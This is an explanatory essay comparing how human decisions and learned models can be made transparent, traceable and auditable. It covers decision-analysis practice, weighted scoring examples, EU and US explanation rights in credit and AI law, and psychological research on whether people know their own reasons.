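# Transparency and auditability as standards for decisions: human reasons compared with learned models

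## What does decision analysis ask of a good decision?

People apply the standards of transparency and auditability to decisions that others make for them. A patient or taxpayer may want to see how a hospital or ministry made a choice, and may want someone independent to check it. Decision analysis, which took shape in the United States in the 1960s, offers one of the more exact accounts of what to check. It breaks a hard choice into options, evidence, aims and reasoning, which someone else can examine one at a time. Its founders were thinking of human decision-makers, who can state what they want and why they chose as they did. Computer programs that learn from data now make or shape many of the same choices, using rules that nobody wrote down. How far the standard applies to these programs depends on what it requires.

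Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, named decision analysis. INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a tribute by four colleagues and former students, recounts that a participant in a seminar he was teaching at General Electric asked whether the theory could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard answered "Of course", then spent the night wondering how. In *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, Howard and Matheson (1984) describe decision analysis as capturing the essence of a situation "in a formal but transparent manner". Ralph Keeney calls it "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complex for common sense used informally. Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* explains how a confused decision maker with conflicting aims can examine their own feelings systematically until the trade-offs are clear.

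All of these require the decider to see clearly, and governments extended that requirement to outsiders. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for British officials, lists transparency and the "ability to provide an audit trail" among its criteria for choosing a technique. It prefers analysis to informal judgement partly because explicit scores and weights leave such a trail, and anyone who finds them inappropriate can point to them and ask for a change.

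### Process and outcome

Decision analysts judge a decision by how someone made it, given what that person could know at the time. *Would You Know a Good Decision if You Saw One?*, an article for petroleum engineers, defines a good decision as one "logically consistent with the decision maker's beliefs, alternatives, and preferences", and a good outcome as a result the decision maker values highly. A good decision can therefore have a bad outcome. Suppose a well costs £10 million to drill, and the company's geologists estimate a 30% chance of finding oil worth £60 million. Drilling would gain £8 million on average, so a company that can bear the loss should drill. There is a 70% chance that the well will be dry, but the decision to drill would still have been good if that happened.

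There are also practical reasons for taking this view. Somebody may have to approve a choice years before its results arrive. The ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016) points out that managers see only the results of the option they took. If the oil company had walked away, nobody would have learned what lay under the ground. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport executives, adds a motive closer to auditing, since those executives want a decision they can defend when legislators, journalists or their own staff ask about it later.

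The same guide quotes business writers who go too far in calling outcomes "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality". The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* states more carefully that better decisions lead to better outcomes on average. A poker player learns almost nothing about their play from losing one hand, but a good deal from losing steadily over fifty thousand. So the case for ignoring results is strongest where choices are rare and unlike one another, as with a nuclear waste site or a new factory. It is much weaker for a bank that approves ten thousand similar loans a year, and many uses of learned models are more like the bank's lending.

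### The six elements and their records

If the outcome cannot show whether a decision was good, we have to judge the decision by what was visible when it was made. *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, by Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, gives the usual list of six requirements, which practitioners call decision quality. The right-hand column below shows what evidence each requirement should leave when a health board chooses where to put a clinic.

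| Element | What it requires | Record it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Agreement on the purpose, the scope and what to take as given | A statement of the problem, with the names of those who agreed to it |
| Alternatives | Several feasible options that really differ | The list of sites, including those the board dropped early, and why |
| Information | Relevant facts from reliable sources, with uncertainty put as probabilities | The data and estimates, with their sources and dates |
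| Values | Clarity about what the decider wants and would give up to get it | The criteria and their weights, and who set them |
| Reasoning | An argument from the other elements to the choice | The calculation, and tests of how far it depends on its inputs |
| Commitment | Readiness to act | A dated decision, with a budget and a person responsible |

Spetzler and colleagues don't prescribe any records, so those in the table follow the spirit of the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's guidance on the quality of analysis. It calls for a data log and a specification document that the person commissioning the work signs off. An assumptions log should give each assumption's likely effect and reliability. A decisions log should state what each decision was, who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. An auditor will often find the names and dates more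 useful than the reasons.

Commitment seems different from the other items on the list, since a person can reason perfectly well and then do nothing. It was added because of Myron Tribus, a Xerox client of Howard's circle. According to INFORMS, Tribus had taken up the quality-management movement and pressed the analysts about their practice, and they came to accept that knowing the best action is different from getting a large organisation to take it. A record of commitment is also useful for auditing because it names somebody who has to answer for the choice.

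Spetzler and colleagues hold that a decision can be no better than the weakest of its six elements. In one of their cases, engineers at a Canadian oil company wanted to extract bitumen from remote land with a new technology and refine it on site. Management repeatedly rejected the proposal. When the board finally insisted on a proper set of alternatives, the most valuable option turned out to be using the new technology and leaving the refining to others. Checking the engineers' original calculations would not have revealed this, because they covered only one option.

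Not every analyst cares about the record. In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips treats a decision model as something an anxious client can use to try out possible futures and can then discard. The head of Britain's largest computer company once came to Phillips to test assumptions about how to spend £200 million, watched the results change on the screen, and suddenly announced that the computer could be closed. Phillips never found out what the client decided. The client's thinking may have been excellent by the standard of the six elements, but an auditor a year later would have found little record of it.

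### A worked example

The values and reasoning records usually take the form of an additive value model. It gives each option a an overall value

V(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

where vᵢ(a) is the option's score on attribute i, commonly from 0 to 100, and wᵢ is the attribute weight, meaning how much that feature counts in the overall judgement. The weights add up to 1. The health board has two sites to compare on three attributes. Higher scores are always better, so a high score on cost means a cheap site.

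| | Access | Cost | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Site A | 80 | 40 | 50 | 62 |
| Site B | 50 | 70 | 90 | 64 |

Site A scores 40 points for access, 12 for cost and 10 for speed, for a total of 62. Site B scores 25, 21 and 18 on the same criteria, for a total of 64, so it ranks two points higher.

An auditor would want to know how easily that result could change. Let access have weight w, and let cost and speed share the remainder in their present ratio of three to two. Site A then totals 44 + 36w and Site B totals 78 − 28w. The two are equal when 64w = 34, so w is about 0.53. The board gave access a weight of 0.5, but anyone who would give it slightly more, above 0.53, should prefer Site A.

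The ranking is just as sensitive to the scores. The sites would tie if Site A's access score rose from 80 to 84, or if Site B's speed score fell from 90 to 80. The access score should rest on a measurement, such as average travel time, and a judgement about how good that travel time is. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) recommends keeping the two separate in rigorous work, because experts can dispute the measurement but only the decision-maker can supply the judgement. In its example of a crisis call centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

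A weight measures the value of moving from the bottom of a scale to the top, so it has no meaning apart from that scale. The clinic example assumes that somebody fixed the ends of each scale beforehand. Many analysts instead give the best available option on each scale 100 and the worst 0. If the board rescaled its scores that way but kept the same weights, each site would total exactly 50. The remedy is "swing weighting", in which the participants compare the swings from worst to best on each attribute and set the weights accordingly. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters enormously to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it should carry little weight in the choice. A board that gave access a weight of 0.5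 because "access is important" has made a mistake that an auditor can find by asking how it chose the figure.

Adding up weighted scores is valid only if the trade-off between any two attributes does not depend on the level of a third. The Government Analysis Function tells practitioners to listen for the words "it depends", which suggest that this condition fails. If a board member says that opening early is worth a lot, but only if patients can get to the place, a weighted sum no longer represents what that member wants. More general formulas can handle this and uncertainty, but the 2009 manual suggests that it is often better to ignore such complications to keep the model simpler and more transparent. Decision analysts were therefore giving up some accuracy for intelligibility well before anyone asked for this in machine learning.

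The most damaging objection is that the weighted sum includes cost. The Government Analysis Function's guide says that it never should; analysts should total the benefits first and then ask whether the better option is worth its extra cost. With cost removed and access and speed still weighted five to two, Site A scores about 71 points for benefit and Site B about 61. The board then has to decide whether Site A's ten-point lead justifies its higher cost, and Site B's two-point win in the original sum does not settle that question.

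Disagreement over the inputs does not always prevent a decision, however. Phillips describes a manufacturer whose board spent eleven months failing to approve a safer design for its best-selling product, which had nearly killed a user. Directors disputed some of the probabilities and financial values in the analysis. At a board meeting, Phillips tried their figures in the model one after another, and the old design came out ahead only if three of the changes were made together. No director believed all three, so the board approved the new product at that meeting. In the clinic example, by contrast, a small disagreement over one number can change the answer, so a careful auditor would report that the analysis does not clearly favor either site.

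### Transparency, traceability and auditability

Everything in the last few paragraphs depended on the board showing its working. That phrase covers three different properties, and a decision can have some without the others.

Transparency is the degree to which others can see and understand how someone reached a decision. Traceability is the existence of a record linking a decision, step by step, to its inputs, values and reasoning. If the chair of the health board explains the choice at a public meeting, with the scores on a slide, and the audience follows every step, the decision is transparent to them. It is still not traceable if nobody keeps the slide or takes minutes. A decision can also be traceable without being transparent to patients and councillors, if a board files nine hundred pages of spreadsheets in which every figure leads back to a source but none of them can make sense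 of the pages.

Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can check a decision or a decider against a standard, whether or not the outsider understands how the decision was made. Good records make this easier, but some checks don't need them. An inspector can check whether the chosen site meets the rules on wheelchair access without knowing how the board picked it. The inspector could also give the board the same two sites a month later, with the names changed, and see whether it makes the same choice.

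An example in government guidance shows how the three differ in practice. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero wants an analysis to leave "a transparent record of the evidence and assumptions", and works through a made-up case with four options. Option C scores 40 on the first criterion in the table of agreed scores but 80 in the next table, and no note explains the change. When the weights are later altered, Option C overtakes Option A by 83 to 82.5, which the department presents as a lesson in sensitivity. With the original 40, Option C would have scored 75 and Option A would have stayed ahead. The change is probably a slip, and it does no harm in an illustration. The example is transparent, because anyone can follow the arithmetic, and auditable, because anyone can redo it, but its trail has a gap that one line in a decisions log would have filled.

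The Government Analysis Function describes its method as prescriptive, meaning that it indicates what people should choose if they are consistent with their stated preferences. However, a board's members could agree on Site B over lunch and then choose weights that afternoon to produce that result, and even a complete audit trail would look the same as an honest one. The records would support the choice, but whether they also explain how the board made it depends on what counts as an explanation.

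### Deciders that nobody wrote down

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers to data instead of from rules written by people. To build one for siting clinics, an engineer might collect data on a thousand existing clinics, including some measure of how well each has done, and have a computer adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs are close to the known results. A model with only three internal numbers, one each for access, cost and speed, would be as easy to read as the board's table. But many modern models have billions of internal numbers, and no single one represents access.

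A language model is a learned model trained on a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next, and it can therefore answer questions in prose. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as several thousand past siting decisions, to shift its behaviour in a direction its developers want.

To learn what such a model or a person responds to, researchers often work backwards from choices. Fitted weights are attribute weights estimated from a decider's actual choices rather than reported by the decider. In the clinic example, an observer who knows only the scores and that the board chose Site B can infer that access weighed less than about 0.53, provided the additive model holds and the other two weights kept their ratio. Choices between other pairs of sites would narrow the range. The observer could then compare the fitted weights with the stated ones.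 Such comparisons often use correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means that they lie on a rising straight line, 0 that they have no straight-line relation, and −1 that they lie on a falling straight line.

Official guidance has begun to address black boxes, which are deciders whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose route from one to the other they do not understand. The 2025 edition of the AQuA Book gives specific advice on black-box models for each stage of a project. Its definition covers both proprietary models, whose owners keep the workings secret, and models that are hard to understand. A court order might reveal the workings of a proprietary model, but Best Practice and Impact's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for government analysts, says that the workings of some AI systems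 are not easily explained "even by their developers".

The Government Analysis Function acknowledges that black-box models are less transparent than traditionally coded ones, and its advice relies on testing to compensate. Analysts should first ask whether a black box suits the problem. They should hold back part of the data from training so they can test the finished model on new cases, and consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour. Subject experts should validate the outputs. A named approver then signs off that the team has dealt with the risks and ethical questions. Reviews continue afterwards because a model trained on old data can perform worse as the world changes.

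This is sensible, and it mostly relies on auditability where people used to rely on transparency. It also changes which decision is recorded. The logs for a black-box model can show who chose it, what data went in, how it performed in tests and who approved it. These logs document the decision to use the model, but they may contain nothing about any single decision the model then makes.

Suppose the health board gives a language model the details of both sites, asks which to build, and gets the reply "Site B". The board's question supplied a frame and a list of options, but there is no record of what problem the model's calculation in effect solved, or whether a third site played any part in it. The facts that affected the answer are somewhere in the question and the training data, and nobody can say which they were. There is no list of weights. An engineer could store every multiplication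 that led to the reply, which would make a far more complete log than any committee's minutes, but no entry would be labelled "access" or "cost". Nobody has signed anything. If the board asks for the six records, the model will write them all within seconds, but the board still won't know whether they describe what produced the answer.

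## What counts as an explanation of a decision?

A patient who asks the health board why it chose Site B may want to know what produced the choice, what the case for it is, or what the board will do next time, perhaps when it picks a site in the patient's town. The word "reason" covers all three, so it is easy to give one when someone wanted another.

A causal explanation is an account of what produced the decision, and it is called faithful if it is accurate. The test is to change the cited factor and see whether the decision changes. A justification gives reasons why a decision is right or acceptable, whether or not those reasons caused it. The test is whether the reasons, if true, would be good enough under the applicable standard, such as a lending policy or a statute. Checking whether they are true is a separate and often easier step. A predictive rule lets an observer predict what the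 decider will do in new cases, and the test is how often those predictions are right. Researchers call an explanation's usefulness for this purpose its simulatability.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank has fitted a scoring model to its past loans, and the model is small enough to read. Every applicant starts with 35 points. The model adds one point for each £1,000 of yearly income and subtracts half a point for each percentage point of income that goes on debt repayments. It subtracts 30 points if the applicant lives in one of a dozen postcode districts. The bank lends to anyone with 50 points or more. An applicant from one of those districts earns £40,000 and spends 40% of it on debt repayments. The score is 35 + 40 − 20 − 30 = 25, so the bank refuses the loan.

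The applicant asks three people why the bank refused the loan. The bank's data scientist says it was because of the applicant's postcode. The branch manager cites the written lending policy, which rules out anyone whose repayments exceed 35% of income. A broker who has sent the bank hundreds of customers says it turns down people who have been in their job for less than two years, and the applicant started fourteen months ago. Suppose someone tests how well each account predicts the bank's last 1,000 decisions, of which 700 were approvals.

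| Account | Would changing this have reversed the refusal? | Would it be an acceptable reason? | Past decisions it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Yes, the score would be 55 | Doubtful, and possibly unlawful | 850 |
| Repayments above 35% | No, clearing every debt gives only 45 | Yes | 640 |
| Under two years in the job | No, the model has no such input | Arguably | 920 |

The data scientist has named a cause, the manager has given a justification, and the broker has the best predictive rule. People who have recently changed jobs tend both to earn less and to live in the listed districts, so job length stands in for two causes at once and predicts better than a factor the model actually uses. The manager's policy does worse than guessing "approved" every time, which would get 700 right, and this is good evidence that the bank does not follow its policy.

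A person deciding which bank to try should follow the broker's advice, but it would mislead an applicant who waited ten months and applied again from the same address. It would also stop working if a large employer opened in one of the districts and gave its residents steadier jobs, because the model would still deduct 30 points.

The causal test can mislead too. If the applicant earned £30,000, the score would be 15. A different postcode would raise it to 45 and clearing the debts would raise it to 35, so neither change alone would get the loan. Changing both would raise it to 65, but someone who varied one factor at a time might conclude that neither mattered.

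### Beliefs, desires and mechanisms

If the applicant pressed the broker, the broker would probably say something like "they hate risk, and they think people who change jobs are risky". The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining things the intentional stance, and set it out in a 1987 book of that name. An observer who takes this stance towards something assumes that it is rational, then works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purposes. The observer predicts that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

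Dennett contrasted predicting what a thing will do from its beliefs and desires with predicting it from the thing's design or physical make-up. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle work out its next move by tracing the currents in its circuits or by going through its program by hand. It is far quicker to assume that the machine wants to win and can see that its queen is in danger.

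Dennett held that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in ways that can be predicted richly and reliably by attributing beliefs and desires. Many philosophers disagree because they think a belief must be something inside the believer that helps cause its behaviour. Ned Block imagined a machine that held a conversation by looking up each reply in an immense stored table. The machine would pass for intelligent, but Block thought it obviously was not. Both sides can accept that an account in terms of beliefs and desires may predict well even when no separate part of the mechanism corresponds to each belief.

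Such an account fits a learned model, then, if it predicts the model's outputs over some range of cases better than a simpler description would. The bank's model behaves as if it wanted loans repaid and believed that people in the listed districts don't repay. Suppose the bank learns that borrowers in those districts repaid as reliably as anyone else last year. A loan officer with that belief ought to revise it, but the model has no input for this news and will take off the same 30 points until someone refits it. The account therefore fits how the model handles everyday applications, but not how it responds to new evidence about the districts. A language model could take this news as input and change its answer, so an account based on beliefs would fit it over a wider range of cases, though the account's failures would also be harder to find.

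The same caution applies to fitted weights. If a language model's choices between clinic sites match a weight of 0.6 on access, saying that the model gives access the most weight describes a pattern in those choices. The model need not use a weight of 0.6 in its internal computation.

People routinely give intentional explanations of one another's decisions, citing aims and beliefs, and decision analysts keep records in similar terms. No one expects a health board to explain a decision by describing its members' brain activity. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and colleagues, argues from this practice that people and models should be held to equal standards. But an intentional explanation can easily seem better supported than it is. "She refused because she thought the loan too risky" makes the refusal sound sensible, helps to predict the next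 one, and is phrased as a causal claim, so a listener may not notice that nobody has tested whether her belief caused the refusal.

### When a justification is enough

In a policy debate, the cause of someone's opinion rarely matters. A minister may propose a housing subsidy because an election is coming, but that doesn't make the arguments about rents and building costs any better or worse. Likewise, a councillor can check the travel times and weights in the health board's analysis, and accept or reject the case for Site B, without knowing that the chair lives next to it.

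Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, wants to bring credit decisions closer to this. He takes from the philosophy of science the distinction between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (what supports it). Technical explanations of a credit model belong to the context of discovery, and Górski argues that they often don't help consumers understand the decision. They may tell people only that a black box was involved, or give them formulas and weights without showing how these apply to their own situation. A refused applicant also wants to know whether the lender was entitled to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point, credited to Edwards and Veale, that an accurate account of how much each input contributed is not a meaningful explanation if the person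 cannot use it to contest or correct anything.

However, a justification is nearly useless for finding discrimination. Suppose 200 of the bank's applicants have repayments above the 35% ceiling. The bank refuses all 100 who live in the listed districts but approves 80 of the 100 who live elsewhere. Every refusal letter could cite the ceiling, which would be a true reason that the policy supports. An investigator who read only the letters would find nothing wrong. The unfairness lies in the difference between the two groups, and the investigator needs to know what caused that difference.

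Even a causal test can miss the problem if it changes the wrong factor. As Górski notes, data that seem neutral can stand in for race or gender. If most people in the listed districts belong to one ethnic minority, changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity would not change the decision, because the model doesn't use ethnicity as an input. A faithful explanation that named the postcode would at least prompt the investigator to ask who lives there.

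The branch manager justified the refusal without looking at the model. A law that required only justifications would therefore let the bank keep its postcode penalty. Górski proposes interpreting the legal right to an explanation as covering both a technical explanation and a legal justification, which would avoid this problem. Legislators and courts have differed on which of these to require.

### Data protection law in the European Union

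The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person bring in a human, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years scholars disputed whether these provisions created a right to an explanation, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, in the regulation's preamble.

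The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how it had reached that assessment, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court held that this was not enough. The agency supplied nothing more, the City of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment, and CK went back to court.

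The information the agency gave CK, including her score, suggested that her credit was very good. The Vienna court saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment that had lost her the contract. If so, the agency's explanation was unfaithful, and anyone relying on it would have predicted the wrong decision.

The Vienna court's expert thought that the agency should give CK the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different people's data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should add a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the CJEU what the law required.

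The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the decision. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, and to show her which of her personal data were used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the system did not excuse the agency from explaining it. If the assessment used for the decision differed from the one CK received, the agency also had to explain the difference.

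This requirement is for a causal explanation. A good argument for refusing CK would not satisfy it if that argument had played no part in her score. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand what led to it. But the explanation has to be both faithful and simple, and a model with billions of internal numbers may have no explanation that is both.

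The Court suggested a possible way round this when it said that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. An agency can find that out by running its model again with altered data, even if nobody understands how the model works. But one refusal usually has several such explanations. The bank in the loan example could truthfully tell its applicant either that an address in another district would have secured the loan or that an income of £65,000 would have done so, since that income brings the score to exactly 50. A bank that wanted to hide its use of the postcode would give the explanation about income. The duty to show which data it used gives some protection, because the bank would still have to reveal that it used the postcode.

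Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. A decision can therefore be auditable even when it is not fully transparent to the person it affects.

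None of this applies when a person makes the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) stresses that the GDPR's provision covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the CJEU extended the provision's reach by holding that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. If a loan officer turns down an applicant after reading the file, however, the applicant can ask for a copy of their personal data but has no right under these articles to be told why.

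The rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a compromise text in the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, seemed to have dropped the change to Article 22. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that the proposal was still before the European Parliament.

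### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended law). The right applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of such a system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems covered include those used for hiring, university admissions, public benefits, credit scores and asylum claims.

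Article 86 of the EU AI Act reaches further than the GDPR because it can apply even when a human made the final choice. It covers a manager who rejects a job applicant after reading an AI system's ranking, but not one who reads only the CVs. The article still treats human and automated decisions differently, but the distinction depends on whether AI contributed.

It is less clear which kind of explanation Article 86 requires. Explaining the system's role means giving a causal account, such as whether the manager followed the ranking or overruled it. The "main elements of the decision" could mean the factors that produced it or the grounds that support it, and a company that can choose will probably offer the grounds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests giving people a short card with each output that explains the output and states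 the limits of that explanation. That would help readers see whether the explanation was meant as a cause.

Credit applicants may not be able to use the article, since it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive does provide it. Article 18(8) of that directive entitles consumers to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. As adopted in 2023, the directive requires member states to apply it from 20 November 2026. It also limits lenders to relevant and proportionate information about a person's finances. A refused borrower can therefore ask both what caused the decision and whether the lender was allowed to consider it.

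The starting date of Article 86 is also uncertain. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for companies, the AI Act's remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, except those that an amending law had postponed. That law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had taken effect six days earlier. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones three sections of the Act to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is not in those sections, so on a plain reading it already applies. But one of them contains the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, and without that rule a company could argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain. Many systems already in use by 2 December 2027 will not have to comply with the Act unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

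### Credit notices in the United States

American law has long required lenders to give reasons for their decisions, whether people or automated systems make them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a consumer must disclose its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out.

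The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rules, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose the real reasons even when their connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. If a person decides, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed in the applicant's record. If an application goes through both, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

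These notices are also brief causal explanations. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. The lender also does not have to show that the decision was wise, but a notice that reveals a strange or unlawful factor gives the applicant something to challenge.

Under the commentary, lenders may choose which reasons to disclose in several ways. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 33 points for income, −14 for repayments and −3 for postcode in the loan example. The refused applicant is 7 points above them on income, 6 below on repayments and 27 below on postcode. The notice would therefore put the postcode first and might add repayments, although clearing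 the debts would not have reversed the refusal. It would leave out income, even though a higher income would have reversed it. The American method and the European suggestion of varying the data are both ways of finding causes, but they can give different ones. In this case, the American notice would be harder for the bank to manipulate.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose any credit score they used in a refusal and the main factors that lowered it. The CFPB warns that this disclosure does not satisfy Regulation B. The factors that lowered an applicant's score may not be the lender's reasons for the refusal.

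In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars about complex algorithms. The second addressed whether lenders using AI could pick reasons from a standard checklist even when these did not accurately identify the real ones (CFPB 2023). The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). This removed its advice on how the duty to give reasons applies to such models, but the duty itself is in Regulation B, which makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

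The American rule applies equally to people and scoring systems, but it is much easier to enforce against a scoring system like the bank's. An examiner can recalculate the 25 points and check whether the notice named the right factors. If a loan officer refused the same applicant and wrote "repayments too high", the file would show that the officer had both the repayment figures and the address, but the only evidence of which one led to the refusal might be the officer's word.

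## How accurately can people say why they chose?

Anyone who checks a refused loan application has to decide how far to trust the loan officer's stated reason, such as "repayments too high". The officer might be lying, or might be confabulating, which means giving a sincere but false account of their own reasons. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how often people confabulate. Their findings differ a good deal, partly because they studied different kinds of decision and partly because they used different methods to find out the true reasons.

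### Stockings and a job applicant

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On their account, someone explaining a choice looks for a plausible cause, using the same everyday theories about behaviour that anyone else would use. The explanation is sometimes right, but only because the theory happens to fit the case.

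In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

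Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, doubt that these shoppers were wrong. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and switches to the newest one whenever it seems no worse than the last. If the stockings are identical, she always ends up with the pair on the far right. If she then says "I went by quality", she has described her rule correctly. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller first made this argument in 1978. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the things that trigger it, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

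Nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, so this defence is a conjecture. It also supports the shopper's self-knowledge more than the usefulness of her answer. Rearranging the table would have changed which pair she chose, so position did affect her choice. Likewise, if a manager interviews four equally good candidates and reliably prefers the last, the other three have reason to complain, even if the manager was thinking only about quality.

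Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran another experiment that was closer to an official decision. Women read a long application from someone who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details. Some readers learned that the applicant was attractive, for example, or had superb academic results, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said how each detail had affected each judgement. A separate group of observers, who never saw the application, estimated how such details would affect someone's opinion.

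For intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects of the five details, and the observers did just as well, with 0.98. For the other three judgements, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were consulting the same theories, such as the common belief that good grades suggest intelligence. Few people expect to like an applicant more because they are about to meet her.

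This comparison with observers was the most valuable idea in the article, but the experiment was a weak test of it. Each correlation rested on only five points, each an average over many people, so a reader who was unusually put off by the coffee, and said so, would have counted as noise. Critics who reanalysed the data with different statistical tests found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. Newell and Shanks also list several later studies in which people explained their own choices better than observers could.

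### Reasons for choices that people had not made

Averages like these can show that a group is mistaken, but they cannot show that a particular person gave a false reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to do that. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table and, in some rounds, asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter passed over the photograph the participant had rejected.

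The analysis covered 118 people and 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of the swaps (13%) at the time. The total rose to no more than 26% after adding swaps they identified in an interview afterwards, even when they also picked out pictures that had not been swapped. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed swaps somewhat more often than those who had two or five seconds. Using pairs of faces that looked less alike made no difference. When the researchers described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted it.

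Independent raters, who did not know which rounds involved a swap, compared the reasons people gave after a swap with those they gave in ordinary rounds. They found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion. Some reasons given after a swap could only be about the substituted face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said she liked the dark hair. Others could only be about the face originally chosen, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn.

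So people can explain a choice they did not make, and a listener cannot tell from their manner that anything is wrong. This does not show that their ordinary explanations are false. Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility as a radical reading, but they could not check the reasons people gave for their real choices. A person who has lost track of which face they chose may still have known, while choosing, what they liked about it. The participants also had no reason to expect a swap, and the researchers have "no doubt" that most would have seen the swaps immediately if their task had been to look for them.

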